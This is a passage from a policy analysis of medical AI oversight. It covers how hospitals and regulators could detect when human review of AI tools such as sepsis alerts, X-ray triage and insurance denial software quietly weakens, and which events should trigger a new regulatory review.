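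In October, the FDA included AI in its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). On December 3, ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in the real world (ECRI, 2026). The monitoring framework is still at an early stage, and in November ECRI was looking for American hospitals to help develop it (Health Data Management, 2026, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*).

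In August, ECRI expanded its problem reporting network to capture and investigate mistakes involving AI in patient care (ECRI, 2026). It may be well placed to learn how human factors contribute to these mistakes, because an independent investigator can ask a nurse whether she felt able to ignore an alert. A manufacturer testing its software would have little reason to ask that. Babic and colleagues also want independent investigations of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files the official report.

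### What a hospital can record

Hospitals have most of the information that the FDA lacks, but guidance on monitoring AI tends to focus on accuracy. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, offer hospitals templates that include a test to run before first use, a dashboard that links measurements to planned responses, and a chart of who is responsible for what. They recommend tracking how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones, whether its predicted risks match what happens, and how it performs at the threshold the hospital uses. They stress that clinicians' interaction with a model affects its safety, but none of these core measures would change if clinicians stopped reading the results. The templates are conceptual, and the paper does not test them in a hospital.

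The University of California San Diego's sepsis program does better by recording how nurses respond to its alerts. The hospital could use these records to notice if nurses began sending every alert to a doctor, but it would still have to find out whether they had stopped using their own judgment or the alerts had improved.

Other organizations have kept records of who decided, or will have to:

| Record | What it can show | Who receives it |
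|---|---|---|
| San Diego's alert responses | How nurses answered each alert | The hospital, which published a summary |
| Cigna's internal spreadsheets | Average time doctors spent on each denial | The company, until journalists obtained them |
| Physician reviews in Utah's prescribing pilots | How often doctors agreed with the AI | The company and the state |
| System logs under the EU's AI Act | Events that may reveal a substantial modification | Providers and hospitals, once the high-risk rules apply |

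The central weakness of surveillance is therefore that regulators do not routinely receive these records, even though the information can be collected. The exception is Utah, which collects its reviews because doctors' agreement decides whether its pilots advance.

A radiology department could also estimate effective autonomy from timestamps its computers usually already record. For each film, it could compare when someone first opened the image with when the AI's result took effect, for instance through a treatment, a CT scan or a decision that no reading was needed. The share of films on which the result took effect first would be a minimum estimate.

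For the hypothetical X-ray tool, this method would find the 15 percent of films where emergency doctors acted on a draft report at night, the 8 percent that led to an automatic CT scan, and the 400 routine films a week that nobody opened. It would also find films that software reported alone under a new law. It would miss radiologists who open every film but only glance at it. Viewing times might reveal them, but an expert can sometimes judge a normal film in seconds, so the department would still need to test its radiologists with cases that contain known errors.

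Someone also needs the authority to act on the numbers. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI urges hospitals to decide, when they buy a device, how they will detect failures and who can take it offline. This is good advice for a model that has become inaccurate, but it is less useful when the human check has failed. Switching off the X-ray tool would leave 400 routine films a week unread by either software or a radiologist. The hospital also needs to name someone who can reassign radiologists to those films or stop a protocol that requires nurses to follow an alert.

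### The case against more reporting

Monitoring would be hardest for rural hospitals and those serving poor communities, many of which have not adopted AI tools, according to the AHA. If strict monitoring rules discouraged them from starting, their patients could go without a program that finds collapsed lungs at night, when no radiologist is on duty.

More reports could also make real problems harder to find. Existing reports include cases involving expired test strips and deaths unrelated to the device, and manufacturers often cannot learn more about what happened. In one glucose monitor case, the user refused to help the company investigate. If every hospital reported each time a doctor disagreed with an AI, the FDA would receive far more reports than anyone could read, and most would describe ordinary differences of opinion.

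Software can help sort large numbers of reports. *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Medical Device Recall* describes a model that used public data to predict recalls up to 12 months ahead, with few false alarms. Its developers had repeatedly reported problems with catheters and other devices to the FDA and, to their knowledge, received only written acknowledgments. Their results suggest that even messy reports contain useful warnings. But the model was trained on past recalls of medical devices in general. If a missing human check has rarely led to a recall, the training data would include few examples of that problem.

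The objection about noise applies most strongly to reports on individual cases. A hospital could instead send one figure per device each quarter, such as the share of results that took effect before anyone opened the case. That would be four numbers a year for the X-ray tool, compared with 52,000 films. Regulators could require this figure only for devices whose errors could seriously harm someone, in line with the AHA's request for a risk-based approach.

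Staff might learn to satisfy the measurement without examining the films. A radiologist who knows the hospital counts unopened films can open each one and move on, or leave it on the screen while answering email if the hospital records viewing time. The figure would be more reliable if hospitals used it to decide where they needed more radiologists, not to discipline individuals.

Small hospitals could let the vendor calculate the figure, since its software already records when it produces each result. They would have to share when their staff opened the images, but would not need to hire an analyst. The vendor would then know if a hospital had stopped reading routine films, but under current American rules this alone would not require it to ask the FDA for a new review.

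## Which events should trigger a new review

A re-review trigger is an event or measurement that requires someone to have a system reassessed. The FDA's rules on device changes set such triggers for manufacturers, but most of the documented gains in autonomy came from hospitals, insurers or clinicians. New triggers would have to cover those gains without requiring a regulator to review every software patch.

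### The cases side by side

| Case | Route to more autonomy | Who made the change | Who knew | Rule requiring a review of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pumps | Software updates | Manufacturers | Manufacturers and the FDA | FDA rules on device changes |
| Sepsis alert at UC Davis | Workflow change | Hospital | Hospital and its nurses | None |
| Stroke triage | Growing reliance | Stroke teams, probably without deciding to | Unclear, but the FDA suspected it by 2022 | None |
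| Danish breast screening | Workflow change, then a new score limit | Capital Region | The region, then readers of its published results | None that clearly applied |
| Cigna's PxDx | Workflow change | Cigna | Cigna, until documents leaked | None, though many states require a doctor to review each denial |
| nH Predict | Workflow change (a performance target) | naviHealth | Its managers and staff | None, though Medicare requires a professional to review each denial |
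| Doctronic's second stage | Regulator drops a requirement | Utah and the company | Both, and the public | The state agreement; the FDA's role is unsettled |

Only the pump makers had to change their software. In the other six cases, the human check could weaken without any change to the program. Someone in charge usually knew about this but had no duty to have the system assessed again. Cigna had spreadsheets of its doctors' review times, naviHealth set its own target, and the Danish region chose its own score limit.

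Stroke triage is different because there may have been no decision to report. Manufacturers had labeled the stroke software for triage, and no hospital is known to have decided that specialists could diagnose from an alert. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) calls an important choice about a system's purpose, threshold, population or priorities an "unclaimed decision" when nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying it.

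The changes also differ in whether they hurt anyone. Cancer detection rose in the Danish region after it stopped using a second reader for low-scoring exams, while some patients covered by the American insurers had to fight for months to overturn a denial. Triggering a review should therefore not imply that the change was harmful.

### Writing down the human role

A hospital can't tell whether the human role has shrunk unless someone recorded what it was. Liu and Liu propose that hospitals give important AI systems a conditional authorization, in addition to any approval from a regulator. The authorization would specify the purpose, patients, workflow, degree of autonomy, human oversight and responsible owner, and would remain valid only while those conditions held. The hospital would reassess the system at set intervals and after any material change.

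For the hypothetical chest X-ray tool, the authorization might state that a radiologist opens and judges every film, and that the tool may reorder the queue but not order tests. Leaving films unread or ordering CT scans automatically would then clearly breach the authorization. Liu and Liu also want hospitals to specify who reviews an output, when, with what information, and with what authority to override it. Under this proposal, Melissa Beebe's hospital would have had to state in writing that a nurse needed a doctor's permission to override a sepsis alert.

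Other proposals also cover more than the software. A British commission on AI in health care published its recommendations on September 10, 2026, according to the government press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission called for regulation that is "lifecycle-based, and system-wide" because AI products depend on the workflows and people around them. The commission also favors authorizing products in stages, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the plates that learner drivers display in Britain.

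In an interview with Penn LDI, the health economist Alon Bergman described an AI license limited to one setting, such as a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would have to match the median human score on all three parts of the U.S. medical licensing exam and then practice under supervision. Its license might let it take patient histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. Bergman argues that reviewing the underlying model is not enough because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer."

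The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), written for states, takes a simpler approach. It has separate licensing roles for informational and autonomous AI, so a system that moved from advising to acting would presumably need a new license. But the bill requires a two-thirds vote of the licensing board for any rule that restricts what AI may do, so a board that discovered a new way for systems to gain autonomy could find it hard to add a trigger for review.

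### A new power to act

The most direct trigger is a change in what the software may do without someone's approval. Whoever makes the change would know about it, whether a manufacturer's engineer, a hospital technician or a manager writing a protocol. This trigger would have prompted a review at each step in the development of insulin pumps and for the sepsis protocol at UC Davis, and it would prompt one for Doctronic's second stage. It would have missed PxDx, because on paper Cigna's doctors still approved every denial, and stroke triage, because nobody gave that software a new power.

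Trivial actions, such as automatically booking a routine blood pressure check, would cause false alarms. The rule could avoid most of them by listing the actions that trigger a review, such as giving a drug, ordering an invasive test or refusing payment. Defaults are a bigger problem, because if software sends an order unless a doctor objects within 30 seconds, the hospital can claim that the doctor approved it. The rule should not count a doctor's silence as approval.

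This trigger would have to apply to AI agents repeatedly, because staff may hand over more tasks as treatment goes on. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes renewing authorization in proportion to material changes, without repeating formal consent for routine adjustments. It treats the clinician's approval and the patient's as separate, since a patient may accept an agent that schedules appointments but not one that changes a prescription.

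Carmakers already work under a similar rule. UN Regulation 156 requires them to assess and record whether a software update will "add, alter or enable" functions that were not present or enabled when authorities approved the vehicle type (UN, 2021). The word "enable" covers features that are switched off when the car is sold and activated later. The regulation also counts changes to configuration settings as updates.

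For each update, the carmaker must consider whether its earlier test results still cover the vehicle. It records the update's purpose, the systems the update may affect and whether the company sought approval. If a modification affects the vehicle type's technical performance or the required documentation, the carmaker must notify the authority that approved it. The authority then decides whether the existing approval still holds or more testing is needed. The European Union has added the regulation to its vehicle-approval requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, amendments to the regulation passed with no votes against. They became binding on June 4, 2026, under a notice from the UN (2026).

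A medical version of the regulation could require manufacturers to record whether each update lets the device do anything alone that the authorized version could not. The FDA's steps for software changes include questions about new hazards and clinical functions, but none directly about this. Copying the regulation would not be enough, because it applies to manufacturers. A hospital can let a device act alone without any software update if it stops reading the films itself, just as a taxi company could tell its drivers to stop watching the road.

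### A missing reader

Removing a human reader is easier to detect because a department has to change its schedule or reading rules to do it. Its managers would know first, and its imaging system would show which films nobody had opened. This trigger would have required a review in Denmark before November 2021. It would also apply to the hypothetical department that leaves 400 routine films a week unread.

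Removing a human check is sometimes safe. The MASAI trial in Sweden supported using one reader for most mammograms, so a program that closely copied its procedure should need only a short review. A radiologist's sick day should not count as a removal, so the rule could cover only changes that managers write into a protocol or that last longer than a month.

The easiest way to evade the rule is to keep someone who signs without looking, as former employees said Cigna's doctors did. Regulators could catch this by treating a case as unread if the signer never opened the record, but they would still miss a radiologist who opens every film and only glances at it.

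### New users and patients

The FDA already reviews some changes in who uses a device, as it did when the maker of BriefCase broadened the stated users. A trigger for hospitals would require a review when a hospital makes the same change by giving more staff access. The hospital could detect wider access from login records, and could detect use on a new patient group from patients' ages and diagnoses.

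This might have revealed that stroke alerts were going to staff who do not normally interpret brain scans. It would have caught nothing at Cigna, at naviHealth or in the Danish program, because the issue in those cases was not a new group of users or patients.

False alarms would be common, because a hospital's mix of patients is always changing and doctors often have good reasons to use a device off-label. One child's X-ray should not trigger a review, but a new pediatric clinic that sends the tool 50 films a week probably should. Manufacturers could avoid the trigger by describing users broadly from the start, as the maker of the first stroke triage product did.

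### Fewer overrides and faster reviews

Growing reliance has no starting date, so a hospital can detect it only by measuring what reviewers do. Suppose reviewers used to reject 3 percent of a system's outputs and now reject 1 percent. The hospital first has to rule out chance. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new override rates, the number of cases it needs in each period is roughly:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

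The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real fall of this size, at 80 percent. For a fall from 3 to 1 percent, *n* is about 7.85 × 0.039 ÷ 0.0004, or 765 cases in each period. The hospital would expect about 23 overrides in the first period and eight in the second.

The X-ray tool processes 1,000 films a week, so its department would have the 765 cases needed for each period within days. If it counted only the 80 films flagged each week, it would need almost ten weeks. In San Diego, where a nurse received fewer than two sepsis alerts a month, one nurse would need more than 30 years to answer 765. The hospital could use this test on its nurses as a group but not individually. Detecting a smaller change, such as a fall from 3 to 2 percent, would take about 3,800 cases in each period.

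Repeated testing causes false alarms. A hospital that compared each week with the one before would get two or three a year for each product, about half of them apparent declines. Weekly comparisons could also miss a slow decline, because each week would look much like the last. It is better to compare each quarter with a fixed baseline from when the hospital started using the system.

Even a real fall in the override rate could mean either that reviewers have stopped looking or that the software makes fewer mistakes. Planted errors can tell these apart because the hospital knows the right answers. If reviewers caught 60 percent of planted errors last year and catch 20 percent of equally difficult ones this year, they have become less attentive, however good the software now is. By the same formula, detecting that drop requires about 20 planted errors in each period, or a few more by a calculation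 better suited to such small numbers. That is far fewer than 765 because the difference is much larger.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, though, and reviewers who suspect a test may look more carefully. A hospital therefore also needs blinded audits of accepted outputs to count the real errors that reviewers missed and check whether patients are worse off.

A fall in review time is an unreliable trigger. There is no evidence that Cigna's doctors had ever spent longer on PxDx denials, so such a trigger might never have fired, whereas a minimum review time would have caught the problem at once. Better software can also legitimately speed up reviews, as UnitedHealthcare's tool for finding evidence in patients' records may have done. Staff could evade a measure of review time by leaving files open, and a measure of rejection rates by rejecting a few unimportant outputs.

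Liu and Liu list repeated override patterns, complaints and declining trust among their warning signals. An unusual lack of overrides should also count. At naviHealth, requests for extra days probably fell as the company tightened its target, so an override trigger might well have caught that change.

### Foundation-model updates

None of the cases in the table clearly involved an update to a foundation model, so this trigger addresses a risk that is still mostly theoretical. The AI company would know about an update first, and the device maker might learn of it only from a notice or its own tests. Liu and Liu recommend contracts that require notice of material changes and give hospitals access to version histories and audit logs. Where feasible, hospitals should also be able to return to an earlier version.

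Requiring a review after every update would cause too many false alarms. A hospital using ten products built on a model that changed monthly would face 120 reviews a year, most of which would find nothing. An AI company could also evade the requirement by calling a significant change routine maintenance.

Device makers could avoid the trigger by staying on an old version, but this is not always safe. Ardic and Dinc note that a locked model makes the evidence easier to interpret, but that controlled updates may be needed to maintain performance as conditions change. A better rule would require the maker to go to the regulator only if repeat tests after an update showed that the device gave more direct instructions, took new actions or made more dangerous errors.

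### Volume thresholds and expiry dates

A volume threshold would require a review once a system has handled a set number of cases, which the vendor's software can easily count. PxDx would have passed a threshold of 100,000 denials within a month. Epic's first sepsis model would also have faced a review long before it reached hundreds of hospitals, though its main problem was accuracy.

The total number of cases is a poor measure of autonomy. The X-ray tool would reach 10,000 films in ten weeks even if radiologists read every one. If the threshold counted only outputs that took effect without anyone reading them, the department that skips 400 films a week would reach 10,000 after 25 weeks, and a department that read everything would never reach it. Companies could still stay below a threshold by splitting a product into several smaller ones or counting each hospital separately.

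An expiry date triggers a review even if nobody notices a change. The license that Bergman describes would last one or two years. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarizes a related proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues to repeat benchmark tests annually and have a board review measures of clinical performance. If the first stroke triage authorization had lasted two years, it would have come up for renewal twice before the FDA's 2022 letter. A reviewer who asked how stroke teams used the alerts might have found the problem sooner, but rerunning the benchmarks would not have revealed it.

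Reviewers would find nothing wrong in most scheduled reviews. If all 1,357 cleared AI devices in one recent count needed renewal every two years, the FDA would have about 680 extra reviews a year.

Companies may also fail to produce the evidence on time. Hillis and colleagues point to drugs that regulators approve early on preliminary data. For many of these drugs, the confirmatory trials have either not been completed or failed to verify a benefit. The same could happen with medical AI, especially if hospitals depended on a product and the regulator hesitated to withdraw it.

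Regulation 156 avoids such a sudden withdrawal. A carmaker's certificate for its update process lasts at most three years, but existing vehicle approvals remain valid when the certificate expires. As a compromise, a medical regulator could let a hospital keep using a system whose approval had expired only if a person judged every output.

### Three possible responses

Many changes to a system need only a written record, and a hospital can assess others itself, so a trigger doesn't have to mean going back to the FDA.

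| Response | Events that could require it |
|---|---|
| Record it | A model update that passes the same tests; a short absence of a reader; rising volume with every case still read |
| Reassess locally | A fall in overrides or review time; a new patient group within the authorization; removal of a second reader where the authorization allows it |
| Return to the regulator | A new power to take a serious action alone; removal of the last reader; a sustained move to users or patients outside the authorization |

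A hospital that reassesses a system should be able to stop the change. Under Bressman's proposal, a hospital's AI committee could revoke a system's permission for a particular task, or switch the system off, if it failed to meet set thresholds. Liu and Liu suggest that a smaller hospital without such a committee could use an existing safety lead and share technical experts with other hospitals in the region.

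A hospital has a conflict of interest when it reviews a change that saves it money. Liu and Liu would therefore let at least one named person or body outside the team running the system, such as an ethics committee or patient group, start a review. A nurse in Beebe's position could then take her concern to someone who had not written the protocol. Patients can only raise concerns about software they know about. In a 2023 survey that Liu and Liu cite, 62.7 percent of American adults said it was "very true" that notifying them of AI use in their care was important.

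The third response would need a new law in the United States, because a hospital that only uses a device generally has no duty to file for a change. Congress could require the hospital to notify the manufacturer and the FDA of the new use, and let the FDA decide whether the existing evidence covers it. The hospital would not have to prepare a full submission for software whose code it has never seen.

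Hospitals that build their own models could prepare more of the evidence themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. By contrast, UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* calls for one approach to health AI tools, regardless of who developed them.

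A university that built its own sepsis model has the code, data and experts to test an update, so it may not need outside review of each one. But unnecessary antibiotics are just as harmful to a patient when the hospital wrote the software. A reasonable compromise is to have the same gains in autonomy trigger a review for every developer, even if the reviewer and the paperwork differ.

### The case against more triggers

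More reviews would delay improvements. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* cites a median wait of 125 days between a complete FDA application and a decision, and notes that the work starts long before the application is complete. A company that retrained its model every three months would have a newer version ready before the FDA had decided on the last one. The paper calls filing for every modification infeasible and favors more attention to how a company develops and tests its software.

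This is a strong argument against requiring a new review for every update, but a weaker one against requiring a review when the last human reader is removed. A hospital that still has its radiologists can keep them for another 125 days while it waits. If it has already lost them, it might have to choose between using unreviewed software and leaving scans unread, so the rule would need an emergency exception with a short time limit.

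Monitoring takes staff time, and Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) warns that hospitals will not widely adopt surveillance that is too expensive or burdensome. The paper recommends concentrating AI-specific monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm. Limiting triggers to meaningful harm makes sense, but a device's predictability is a poor guide to whether it acts on its own. PxDx's outputs are highly predictable, yet Cigna's doctors seem not to have checked them.

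Companies may also withhold useful features to avoid a review. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* argues that developers already remove time-sensitive alerts and avoid giving specific probabilities so their decision-support software won't count as a device. Requiring a review for each new power could have the same effect on authorized products. However, an urgent alert that a clinician has no time to question is also among the features that most need review.

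The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues more broadly that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their own proposal, which nobody has yet tested, could also delay beneficial systems, duplicate existing oversight and favor large organizations.

Triggers based on measurements can also discourage people from measuring. If a falling override rate triggers an expensive review, a hospital has a reason not to calculate the rate. Regulators could require the measurement for every high-risk system and promise not to penalize a hospital that reports a fall and promptly investigates it.
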